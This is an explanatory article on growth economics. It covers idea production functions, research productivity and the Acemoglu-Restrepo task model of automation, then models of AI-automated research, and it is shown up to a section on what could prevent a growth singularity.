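# AI in Scientific Research and Economic Growth: The Acemoglu and Restrepo Task Argument

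## Productivity, ideas and growth: the concepts behind the dispute

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces over time. Economists attribute much of it to better technology, and therefore to the research behind that technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect growth by helping firms do existing work more cheaply and by helping scientists and engineers develop new products and production methods. Economists disagree about how much the second use will add to economic growth.

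Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 1% to productivity in ten years. He left out changes to science because he thought them unlikely in that time. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has explored cases in which AI speeds up discovery and growth rises a great deal. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) attribute the difference to the fact that Acemoglu models machines taking over tasks from workers, while Jones models the production of new ideas. Their views are closer than this contrast suggests, because Jones's recent work puts considerable weight on the slow steps that hold everything else back.

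### Output, productivity and two kinds of gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It can grow because people work more hours, because firms install more machines, or because the same hours and machines yield more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by an index of labour and capital combined, measures the last of these. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. TFP growth averaged 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, and 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. An extra half a percentage point a year would be a very large change relative to these rates.

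TFP is a residual, and people often read too much into it. Technology drives it in the long run, but it also reflects anything else that changes output without changing measured inputs, such as a shift of work towards better-run firms or errors in the data.

A new technology can raise output in two ways that look alike at first. A level effect is a one-time rise in the path of output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year, and one invention would raise its output by 10% over a decade and then have no further effect, while another would permanently raise its growth rate to 3%. After ten years, either invention would have put output about 10% above its old path. After fifty years, output would still be 10% above that path with the first invention, but 63% above it with the second. It is therefore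 hard to tell from a decade of data, or a ten-year forecast, which kind of gain is under way.

### Why ideas differ from other goods

Growth theory puts research at its centre because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same design, theorem or piece of software at once, and nobody has less of it as a result. Economists call a machine or an hour of an engineer's time rival, because no other firm can use it while one firm is using it.

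Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) builds a theory of growth on this property and illustrates it with a maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Suppose the firm had also doubled its engineering time, and 20,000 hours had produced a 30-megabyte drive. Twice the factories, workers and engineering hours would then give three times the storage. Doubling every input more than doubles output because every factory can use the same design at no extra cost.

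Knowledge can therefore raise output per person without limit, but skills cannot. Each worker has to learn arithmetic afresh, and that skill is lost when the worker dies, while a blueprint can still be used after its author's death. Ideas also cost money to create, so firms will invest in them only if they can keep some of the benefit, for instance through patents or secrecy. In Romer's account, growth thus comes from deliberate spending on research, whereas in earlier models technical progress came from outside the economy.

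### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that links research effort and existing knowledge to the arrival of new knowledge. A common form is

growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by TFP, and S is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The product α·A^(−β) is research productivity, the growth that each unit of effort yields. α measures how effective researchers and their tools are at a given level of knowledge, so an AI research tool would affect α. The exponent β determines how fast ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 3, doubling A cuts research productivity to an eighth.

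Romer's model is the case in which β is zero. Growth is then proportional to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. But the number of researchers has multiplied without a matching rise in growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) puts average US growth at about 2% a year over the last 200 years, despite substantial increases in research spending. In 1995 Jones proposed letting β be greater than zero, which gives what economists call semi-endogenous growth. Research still produces growth in this version, but a steady growth rate requires ever more research.

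The arithmetic is short. Growth stays constant only if α·S rises exactly as fast as A^β does, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (growth rate of α + growth rate of S) / β

With β at 3, a fixed α and research effort growing 3% a year, knowledge grows 1% a year. The formula uses the growth rates of α and S, not their sizes. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a recent model in this tradition, also separates what determines the growth rate from what determines the level of output.

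Suppose now that an AI tool doubles α once, overnight. Growth doubles at first, from 1% to 2%. But faster growth uses up the easier ideas sooner, research productivity falls faster than before, and growth drifts back to 1%. By then A^β is twice what it would have been, so A is higher by a factor of 2^(1/β). For β = 3 that is 1.26, a gain of 26%. Solving the equation year by year gives this path:

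| Years after α doubles | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge compared with no AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| Long run | 1.0% | 26% higher |

In this framework, a single improvement in research tools, however good, has only a level effect. Permanently raising growth from 1% to 2% would require α to keep rising 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, on top of the growth in S. A level effect can still be large. If the tool made research ten times as productive, knowledge would be about 49% above its old path after ten years and eventually more than double it.

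The effect of the one-time doubling of α depends on β. It eventually doubles the level of knowledge if β = 1, and permanently doubles the growth rate if β = 0, which is Romer's case.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt to measure β is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided a growth rate by the research effort behind it to see whether the ratio fell over time, both for the whole US economy and for individual industries, products and firms.

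Computer chips are their leading example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. To measure the research behind it, they added up the research spending of more than 35 semiconductor companies, adjusting each conglomerate's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. They then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Maintaining that pace of doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

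For the whole economy, they measured research output by TFP growth, decade by decade from 1930, and research input by investment in intellectual property, again divided by skilled wages. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year, which implies a β of about 3. Two other wage adjustments in their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) give falls of 4.1% and 4.4% a year and a β of 2.5 or 2.6. With a β of 2.5, the long-run gain from doubling α would be 32% instead of 26%.

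The same appendix shows that β varies widely between fields. It is about 0.2 for chips and above 6 on one measure for corn yields, while one of the two measures for cotton shows research productivity rising. The figure for chips is low despite the 18-fold increase in researchers because chip density grew enormously. Research got much harder over the whole period, but only slightly harder with each doubling of density. An economy-wide β of 3 is measured in units of TFP and averages over fields that behave very differently, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold in a given branch of science.

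Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis on three decades of firm-level data from China and Germany and also found diminishing returns. Researchers disagree more about what the decline means.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues mostly compare each period's growth with research from the same period, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and then depreciates. Their evidence comes mainly from agriculture, where the records are good. The objection is fair and could substantially change the estimate for any one decade, but it seems less able to explain away a decline that lasted for most of a century. If research effort grows at a steady rate, ignoring a fixed delay understates research productivity by the same proportion every year, which leaves the downward trend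 unchanged.

Fort and colleagues make a more damaging objection. Measuring research productivity by TFP assumes that growth in ideas turns into growth in output one for one. They examined the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to output, using US Census records on all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, matched to patents. Patents per dollar of research spending rose overall but fell among publicly traded firms, which may be why earlier studies saw a decline. A firm that increased its research spending by 1% got about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the 2010s. The link from ideas to output also held up, as growth in a firm's patents went with growth in its sales per worker, and more strongly in the later years. The growth that weakened after the early 2000s was the part that firms' own patents do not account for. Fort and colleagues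 suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at shutting rivals out.

How far this undermines a β of 3 depends on how much each patent improves technology. If every patent represents the same percentage improvement, then rising patents per dollar contradict any β above zero, so long as α has not risen. If every patent adds the same absolute amount to knowledge, they contradict only a β above one, because a fixed amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. Patent counts cannot show which assumption is right, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas never become patents and that their estimates are correlations. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in which research productivity falls temporarily because the mix of people entering research changes, with no change in how hard ideas are to find.

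If β is about 3, AI-accelerated research will run into harder problems. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce many more ideas, but the rest of the economy may not turn them into output.

### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

Harder problems are one limit on faster research. Another is that production and research both consist of many tasks, and AI may speed up some but not others.

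How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which producers increase their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, the tasks are good substitutes and producers can mostly use whichever is cheaper, but if it is below one, each task is hard to do without.

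Take two tasks of equal weight and an elasticity of one half. With X₁ and X₂ as the amounts done of each, output is

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. If a machine makes the first task twice as fast and nothing else changes, output rises to 1.33. Making it ten times as fast raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times to 1.98. Even if the first task becomes infinitely fast, output only reaches 2, because the second task has become a bottleneck, or weak link. If the elasticity were exactly one, a tenfold speed-up would multiply output by 3.2, and output would have no ceiling.

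The ceiling of 2 assumes that the people who used to do the first task do not help with the second. If they made up half the workforce and all of them could switch, the amount of the second task done would double and total output would reach 4, which is much higher but still finite. Workers cannot always switch, however. A programmer, for example, may not be able to run a clinical trial.

Spending also shifts as prices change. In the example, the first task begins with half of all spending. Once it is ten times as fast, its price has fallen so far that it accounts for only 9%, and the slow task accounts for the rest. The economist William Baumol described this pattern for whole economies in 1967, and it is now called Baumol's cost disease. As farming and then manufacturing became far more productive, their shares of GDP shrank. Sectors where productivity rises slowly, perhaps including many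 services, took up a growing share of the economy and pulled its average growth down towards their own.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extend this reasoning from the production of goods to the production of ideas, where the two brakes act together. Suppose research consists of equal parts analysis and experiments, again with an elasticity of one half, and AI makes analysis instantaneous while experiments take as long as before. Research productivity, α, doubles, and with β at 3 knowledge ends up 26% higher. If every analyst could move to the laboratory, α would quadruple and the long-run gain would be 59%.

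## 2016 to 2022: Acemoglu and Restrepo model automation as machines taking over tasks

The bottleneck examples above took the speed of each task as given. Between 2016 and 2022, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, developed a theory of how tasks pass from people to machines. In their theory, a machine raises productivity only to the extent that it is cheaper than the people it replaces, so an economy can automate a lot of work and gain little. Acemoglu later based his ten-year forecast for AI on this theory.

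In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) traces the idea of machines replacing workers task by task to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. He also lists Joseph Zeira's 1998 growth model among the approach's foundations. Acemoglu and Restrepo added an account of how new tasks for people appear, and a way to estimate both processes from data.

### Output as a combination of tasks

To produce a car, a firm has to design it, buy parts, weld them and assemble them. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat all production as a list of such tasks. With a single product and a single kind of worker, which simplifies Restrepo's version, output is

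Y = [ ∫ y(x)^((λ−1)/λ) dx ]^(λ/(λ−1))

Here x labels a task, y(x) is the amount of that task the economy completes, and the integral adds up all the tasks, each a tiny part of the whole. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is λ. The earlier bottleneck example used this formula with two equally important tasks and λ equal to one half.

Either people or machines can do a task:

y(x) = ψₗ(x)·ℓ(x) + ψₖ(x)·k(x)

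ℓ(x) is the labour that firms put into task x, and k(x) is the capital, meaning equipment or software built for that task. ψₗ(x) and ψₖ(x) are the amounts of the task that one unit of each completes. The plus sign makes people and machines perfect substitutes within a task. A robot that welds car parts can replace a welder completely, although it can do nothing else in the factory.

Firms then choose whichever is cheaper. If w is the wage and r the cost of using a unit of capital, one unit of the task costs w/ψₗ(x) with labour and r/ψₖ(x) with a machine. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and handles ten orders an hour costs the firm $3 an order, and the firm will replace the clerk with software once the software can handle an order for less. Before anyone has invented suitable software, ψₖ(x) is zero and firms use people for the task, however high the wage. Automation is an invention that makes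 ψₖ(x) large enough for firms to switch to capital.

Adding up the tasks that go to each side gives an equation for the whole economy:

Y = [ Γₖ^(1/λ)·K^((λ−1)/λ) + Γₗ^(1/λ)·L^((λ−1)/λ) ]^(λ/(λ−1))

K and L are total capital and labour, and the weights Γₖ and Γₗ reflect how many tasks each performs and how well. Many older models have a similar equation with fixed weights, in which technology makes all labour or all capital more productive. In the task model, automation raises Γₖ and lowers Γₗ.

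### Cost savings, displacement and "so-so" machines

Suppose a firm has costs of 100, of which 60 go to labour, including 2 for one particular task. A new machine can do that task for 5% less, so the task now costs 1.90 and the firm's total costs fall to 99.90. Productivity rises by about 0.1%, which is the task's share of costs (2%) times the cost saving (5%). Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. The multiplication follows from Hulten's theorem, under which a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain times the activity's share of the economy.

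The displacement effect is much larger in this example. The machine is only 5% cheaper, but it takes over the entire task, so everyone who did it has to find something else to do. The firm's wage bill falls 3.3%, from 60 to 58.

Lower costs can bring some of that work back, because a firm that cuts its price sells more. To return its wage bill to 60, this firm would have to sell 3.4% more. If it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by only 0.1%, so sales would have to rise by about 34% for every 1% off the price, which is implausible. If the machine had done the task for 25 instead of 95, costs would have fallen by 1.5%, and sales would have had to rise by only a little over 2% for every 1% off the price. The same number of workers lose the task in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are good enough for firms to adopt but not much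 more productive than the workers they replace.

For labour's share of costs, Restrepo derives a formula that holds when the newly automated tasks are a small part of the total. With one kind of worker, it is

percentage change in labour's share = −D + (1−λ)·s·D·π

D is the percentage of labour's tasks that machines take over, s is labour's initial share and π is the cost saving. In the example, D is 3.3%, s is 0.6, π is 0.05 and λ is zero, because the firm needs the same amount of every task as before. Labour's share falls by 3.2%, from 60% of costs to 58.1%. The second term is positive when λ is below one, because spending shifts away from the cheaper task, as in Baumol's cost disease, and leaves more for labour. It never outweighs the first term, so automation lowers labour's share in the firms that adopt it, whatever λ is.

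In models with fixed weights, cheaper machines reduce labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, and some careful estimates put it below one. The task model resolves this puzzle because labour's share can fall when machines take over tasks from workers, whether the elasticity is above or below one.

Suppose the whole economy resembles this firm, λ is one, workers move freely between tasks, and firms can get any number of machines at the same cost. Labour's share falls from 60% to 58%, but the average wage rises by about 0.2%. Output rises by 3.6%, far more than the 0.1% gain in TFP, because firms use more machines, and nearly all the extra output goes to pay for them. If capital is scarce, wages can fall. Restrepo also points out that displaced workers can lose if they cannot move to other tasks and the productivity gain is modest. In a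 2022 paper that models many groups of workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups that had specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

### Why people still have work

Labour's share stayed roughly constant over most of two centuries of automation. If automation always lowers that share in the industries that adopt it, workers should have been left with very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the stable share by arguing that other inventions kept creating new tasks in which people had an advantage over machines. When American farms mechanised from the second half of the nineteenth century, farm work shrank, but factories and offices created clerical jobs and more specialised manual ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this creation of new tasks the reinstatement effect.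 It raises Γₗ, and it also raises productivity, because a finer division of labour lets the economy produce more.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, built a dynamic model, published in final form in 2018, in which profit determines the pace of both processes. They order tasks from the oldest to the newest, with people's advantage over machines greatest in the newest. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do those from I up to N. Automation moves I forward. A new task moves N forward and replaces the oldest task, so the total number stays the same. A fixed number of scientists, S, divide their time between the two activities:

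tasks automated per year = κₐ·Sₐ

new tasks per year = κₙ·Sₙ

with Sₐ + Sₙ = S. The κs are the number of inventions that each scientist produces in a year.

Scientists work on whatever earns more. A burst of automation raises productivity by more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. Replacing the next worker then saves less and inventing a new task for workers pays more, which draws scientists back towards new tasks. In the long run, new tasks (N) and automation (I) can advance at the same speed, with labour's share stable. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labour, the economy ends up automating everything. In the plain-language brief *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) called the balancing force powerful but added that there is no guarantee it is powerful enough.

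The model also determines growth. If each new task raises labour's productivity by h per cent over the one before, output per person grows at h times the number of new tasks per year. Balance requires κₐ·Sₐ = κₙ·Sₙ, and solving for the split of scientists gives

growth rate = h·S·κₐ·κₙ / (κₐ + κₙ)

Research therefore drives growth in this model, but only people do research. The formula also shows what would happen if AI did some of it.

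If AI doubled the output of every scientist, both κs would double, which would permanently double the growth rate. This result is as strong as in Romer's model, and for the same reason: a scientist here produces the same number of inventions a year no matter how many already exist. If inventions become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, the extra growth would fade and leave a level effect.

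Suppose instead that AI helps only with automation. If both κs start out equal and AI makes scientists ten times as good at automating tasks, most of them would move to inventing new tasks, and growth would rise by 82%. Even if automating a task took no research, growth could only double, because it would be limited by how fast scientists invent new tasks. People would also end up with fewer tasks and a smaller share of income. This is because scientists will invent new tasks only if doing so pays as well as automation, and when automation is so easy, it pays as well only if labour is cheap.

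In a third case, AI systems work as additional scientists. S would then grow with the number of computers, and the growth rate would keep rising with S.

The task framework therefore doesn't require AI's effect on growth to be small. The effect is small when AI takes over a modest share of production, cuts costs modestly, and doesn't change how research is done.

### US labour demand since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used industry data to estimate how much automation had displaced labour in the United States and how much new tasks had reinstated it. They measured labour demand by the total wage bill per person and split its growth into several parts. One is the productivity effect, the growth of output itself. Two smaller parts account for activity shifting between industries with different labour shares, and for firms' responses to changes in the price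 of labour relative to capital, with an assumed elasticity of 0.8. They attributed the rest of the change in an industry's labour share to tasks moving between people and machines. They counted a fall in this remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.3% |
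| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first four decades, the two effects cancelled out. In the next three, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement slowed. Together, these two changes cut labour demand by about a third of a percentage point a year. *A Task-Based Approach to Inequality* (2024), a later joint paper, links the decline in labour's share to the same changes.

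Slower productivity growth accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points by which wage bill growth slowed, and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement accounts for about 0.3. So-so automation could explain part of the productivity slowdown as well as the worse balance, since it would displace more workers and add little output. The breakdown isn't enough to confirm this, because productivity growth could also have slowed for other reasons, such as ideas becoming harder to find or spreading less between firms.

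Another weakness of the method is that displacement and reinstatement are residuals, so they also include anything else that changes an industry's labour share, such as a rise in firms' market power. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the residuals with more direct evidence and found that task content moved against labour in industries with more robots and towards labour in those with more new job titles. This makes their interpretation more credible but does not confirm the exact figures. The method also measures only the net effect when an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, so both effects are probably larger than the table suggests.

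### The direction of AI development

The balance between automation and new tasks depends partly on the kind of AI that companies build. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe AI as a technology platform with many possible uses, unlike industrial robots, which mainly replace people in narrow tasks. Most commercial uses of AI at the time also replaced people, for example in translation, accounting and customer support. They expected much of this to be so-so automation because AI was moving into areas such as speech and image recognition, where people are very good and machines, at least at first, were not.

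Acemoglu and Restrepo gave three examples of AI that would create work. Software could track how each pupil learns and recommend individual teaching, which would require more teachers with more varied skills. Nurses and technicians could use AI to offer diagnoses and treatments they could not offer before. Augmented reality, which overlays digital information on what a worker sees, could let people do high-precision work alongside machines.

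Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that companies may neglect such uses even when they are profitable, because markets are poor at directing innovation. An inventor earns only part of what an invention is worth to the workers who use it and to later researchers who build on it. When one approach is ahead, researchers and firms tend to follow it, even if another would eventually be more productive. The US taxes employment more heavily than machines. Leading technology companies have built their businesses around removing people from production, and they fund much of the research. Some useful applications also need changes outside the technology. Schools would have to hire more teachers, for instance, and doctors might resist giving nurses more responsibility.

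These are reasons to suspect a bias, but Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that they have no definitive evidence of one. A bias towards automation also doesn't always lower productivity, since an excellent machine can greatly raise output while displacing workers. Their productivity argument depends on machines being mediocre, and machines have improved. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that leading models are making genuine advances in coding and in scientific and mathematical discovery. He saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and he still wants to redirect AI towards tools that make workers more effective. The arguments about taxes and inventors' incentives apply however good machines become.

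*The Wrong Kind of AI?* does not discuss AI as a tool for scientific research. Its closest remark is that augmented reality could help factory workers with design tasks. Scientists appear in it as people who develop AI and build on earlier inventions, and in the 2018 model as people who invent machines and new tasks. Neither work estimates what AI could do for science or argues that it could do little. Acemoglu, writing alone in 2024, judged that AI would not change science much within ten years. Restrepo wrote separately about general AI in 2025.

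### How much the simplifications matter

Acemoglu and Restrepo focus on the moment when a machine takes over a task, and give less attention to machines improving at tasks they already do. Such improvements can matter more for growth. In the firm described earlier, capital accounts for 40 of the 100 in costs. If all of that capital became 5% cheaper to use, total costs would fall by 2%, about twenty times the gain from the so-so machine, and no worker would lose a task at first. In a 2018 paper on AI and work, Acemoglu and Restrepo called this the deepening of automation and listed it among the forces that raise demand for labour. Their equations also allow for it through ψₖ(x). Their limited emphasis on it matters for research, where software that already does a calculation may go on improving for decades.

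The model also simplifies by assuming that a machine does either all of a task or none of it. Restrepo answers that the model can allow for machines that need people to run them, as spinning machines did, and for customers who prefer to deal with a person. Such cases can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose an AI system does for $60 what a researcher did for $100, but checking its work costs another $35. The saving falls from 40% to 5%, which turns an impressive tool into a so-so one. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that current AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting".

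The simple rule of multiplying a task's share by its cost saving also becomes unreliable when a machine is far cheaper than people. Restrepo's full formula for the cost saving depends on λ. For a task that starts at 2% of costs, it implies these gains in productivity:

| Cost of the machine (labour = 100) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
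| Almost nothing | 2.0% | 4.1% | no limit |

λ makes no difference for a so-so machine but matters greatly for one that is almost free. A forecast can therefore safely ignore λ if it assumes modest savings, but not if it assumes that AI makes some kinds of research nearly free.

Evidence from firms broadly supports the model. In the studies that Restrepo reviews, firms that adopt automation usually see labour's share fall, while their sales and employment grow relative to competitors. This employment growth is weak evidence that automation raises employment across the whole economy, since adopters may be taking business from other firms. Higher sales per worker are also weak evidence of higher productivity, because replacing workers with machines raises sales per worker even if the firm's costs hardly fall.

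## 2017 to 2019: Economists model AI as a producer of ideas

In the models of Acemoglu and Restrepo, people do all the research, and AI raises productivity by doing some production tasks more cheaply. At a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in September 2017, three groups of economists started instead from the possibility that AI would change how people invent. If it did, its effect on growth would depend on the idea production function, and cost savings in existing production tasks would be a poor guide to that effect.

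### A method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, took their central idea from a 1957 study of hybrid corn by the economist Zvi Griliches. Double-cross hybridisation was a procedure for developing new varieties of corn, rather than a single better variety. Breeders could repeat the procedure for each locality and adapt it to other crops, and Griliches called it the invention of a method of inventing. Optical lenses had a similar effect. They were useful in spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they also let scientists study things that nobody had been able to see.

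Most research tools have a narrow effect. Genetically engineered mice, for example, changed biomedical research but have no use in aerospace. Other technologies spread through the whole economy but do little for research. Economists call a technology general purpose if many sectors use it, it improves rapidly, and it prompts further innovation in the sectors that adopt it. In deep learning, neural networks with many layers learn to make predictions from large data sets. Cockburn and colleagues proposed that deep learning was both a general purpose technology and a method of invention. They expected the resulting growth to outweigh any near-term effect of AI on jobs and productivity, and they thought AI might do at least as much to create new tasks as to displace workers.

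To test this, they used keywords to sort 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014 into learning systems, robotics and symbolic systems, which manipulate symbols by logical rules. After 2009, publications on learning systems in fields other than computer science more than doubled in seven years, to just under half of all AI publications. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of learning publications rose from 271 to 970 in neuroscience, from 258 to 600 in biology and from 231 to 516 in medicine. It hardly changed in physics and fell slightly in mathematics.

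This is decent evidence that deep learning was becoming a general purpose technology, but much weaker evidence that it was a method of invention. A count of papers does not measure research productivity, and a medical paper about neural networks may describe a tool for diagnosing patients. The keywords were also broad (one was "decision-making"), and the patents showed less of a shift, with robotics still ahead of learning systems in 2014. Cockburn and colleagues called their analysis preliminary. Their main example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active but had not yet brought a drug to market.

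They also doubted that prediction could replace understanding. A deep learning system might quickly find the double helix in X-ray images of DNA, they wrote, but it would probably take a person with a broader knowledge of biology to notice that the structure suggested how heredity works.

### Putting tasks inside the idea production function

Aghion and colleagues worked out what AI in research would do to growth. They treated research as a list of tasks, such as finding literature, analysing data and running experiments, each of which either people or machines can do. Growth in knowledge is then

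growth rate of A = R · A^(−β)

where R is the research effort that people and machines supply together, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (They write the exponent with φ, which equals 1 − β.) If machines do a share m of the tasks, K is the number of machines and S the number of researchers, then with an elasticity of substitution of one half,

R = 1 / ( m²/K + (1−m)²/S )

The squares appear because automation reduces the number of tasks people have to do and lets the same people concentrate on the tasks that remain. For any other elasticity λ, R follows the task equation that Acemoglu and Restrepo use for the whole economy, with m and 1−m as the weights on capital and labour.

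### If machines do a fixed share of research

Suppose that machines take over a share m of research tasks once and for all, and then become so plentiful that they never hold anything up. The term m²/K vanishes, and research effort becomes S/(1−m)². That is a large increase, but from then on R grows only as fast as the number of researchers. With β at 3 and the number of researchers growing 3% a year, as in the earlier examples, the equations give these results:

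| Share of research tasks automated | Research effort multiplied by | Growth of knowledge after 50 years | Long-run knowledge compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0% a year | same |
| 50% | 4 | 1.2% a year | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 100 | 1.3% a year | 4.6 times |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1.3% a year | 22 times |

Even when machines do 99% of the work, growth returns almost to its old rate because people must still do the last 1%. AI nevertheless has an enormous effect on the level of output, even if the long-run growth rate is unchanged.

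The multipliers are also upper limits. With only ten machines per researcher, each as fast as a person, research effort could rise at most elevenfold, no matter how many tasks the machines could do.

If the elasticity is exactly one, plentiful machines can make up for scarce researchers, and a single rise in m raises long-run growth. Machines come from investment, which grows with output, so research effort permanently grows faster than the number of researchers. The increase in growth can still be small. If people make all the goods and the whole workforce grows 3% a year, automating half of research raises long-run growth from 1% to 1.2%.

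If the elasticity is above one, research does not need people. Aghion and colleagues point out that accumulating machines could then produce explosive growth without further automation, and they take this as one reason to assume an elasticity below one. The argument is weaker if β is as high as 3, since their equations then give no explosion even when machines can fully replace researchers.

### If the share keeps rising

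Now suppose that machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks every year. People always have something left to do, but a given number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. If tasks are hard to substitute (λ below one) and machines stay plentiful, long-run growth is

growth rate of A = ( θ/(1−λ) + growth rate of S ) / β

Automation raises the growth rate for as long as it continues. With λ at one half and β at 3, automating 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year raises growth from 1% to 1.33%. If automation stopped, even with 99% of tasks automated, growth would gradually return to 1%.

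The condition that machines stay plentiful does not always hold. In this version of the model, people make all the goods and part of the output goes into building machines, so the number of machines grows about as fast as output. That is always fast enough if β is below one. But if β is 3 and the workforce grows 3% a year, there are too few machines for the tasks they could do once θ exceeds 0.75% a year, and faster automation then cannot push long-run growth above 1.5%.

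Aghion and colleagues also simulated steady automation of goods production, with no other source of growth. Machines eventually did almost every task, yet growth settled at a constant rate. Because of Baumol's cost disease, about two-thirds of income still went to workers. The same effect may help explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate.

### If machines do all the research

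When machines can do every research task, R equals K, and the number of researchers no longer matters:

growth rate of A = K · A^(−β)

More knowledge raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines produce more knowledge. A 1% rise in knowledge eventually brings 1% more machines, but it also makes the next ideas β% harder to find. If β is below one, the extra machines more than offset the extra difficulty, so each round of the loop is larger than the last. Aghion and colleagues prove that the result is a singularity. If β is exactly one and the workforce is constant, growth is steady. If β is above one, growth fades unless the workforce keeps growing.

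A simplified version of the equation, in which knowledge stands in for machines, illustrates the timing. If β is one half and growth starts at 2% a year, it reaches 4% after 50 years and 20% after 90, and output becomes infinite in year 100. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so the early decades would look much like ordinary growth.

With β at 3, the estimate of Bloom and colleagues for the whole economy, fully automated research would raise long-run growth only from 1% to 1.5% in the running example. This figure assumes that research machines multiply no faster than output, but computers have improved much faster. Aghion and colleagues find that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was about 100 billion times as fast as the Colossus of 1943, a gain of more than 40% a year. If research were only computation and this pace continued, knowledge would grow about 13% a year even with β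 at 3. The effect of automation on growth therefore depends heavily on how much of research is computation and how much needs laboratories, equipment and time.

Automating all production of goods has a different effect from automating all research. Output is then proportional to the amount of capital, and

growth rate of output = g + s·A − δ

where g is the growth rate of technology, s the share of output invested, A the output per unit of capital and δ the rate at which capital wears out. With g at 1%, s at 20%, A at 0.3 and δ at 5%, growth is 2% a year. When A has doubled, after about 70 years, growth is 8%, and after another doubling it is 20%. Growth keeps rising without limit, but output is finite in every year, so this is not a singularity in the strict sense.

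Under one assumption, even partial automation can lead to a singularity. If the elasticity is one in both goods and research, and machines do a share a of goods tasks and a share b of research tasks, the condition is

b / ( (1−a)·β ) > 1

when A stands for TFP. The left-hand side measures how strongly knowledge feeds back on itself. A 1% rise in knowledge eventually raises capital by 1/(1−a)%, since machines help to make more machines, and each 1% of extra capital raises knowledge by b/β%. If machines do half of both kinds of task and β is also one half, the left-hand side is 2, and output becomes infinite in finite time. With β at 3, it is only one third. Even if machines did all the research, they would also have to do more than two-thirds of goods production to bring about a singularity.

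With an elasticity below one, no partial share is enough, because the tasks left to people eventually hold back everything else.

### What could prevent a singularity

If people remain necessary for some essential part of research, the results for partial automation apply. But Aghion and colleagues argue that other bottlenecks could remain even if machines did everything.

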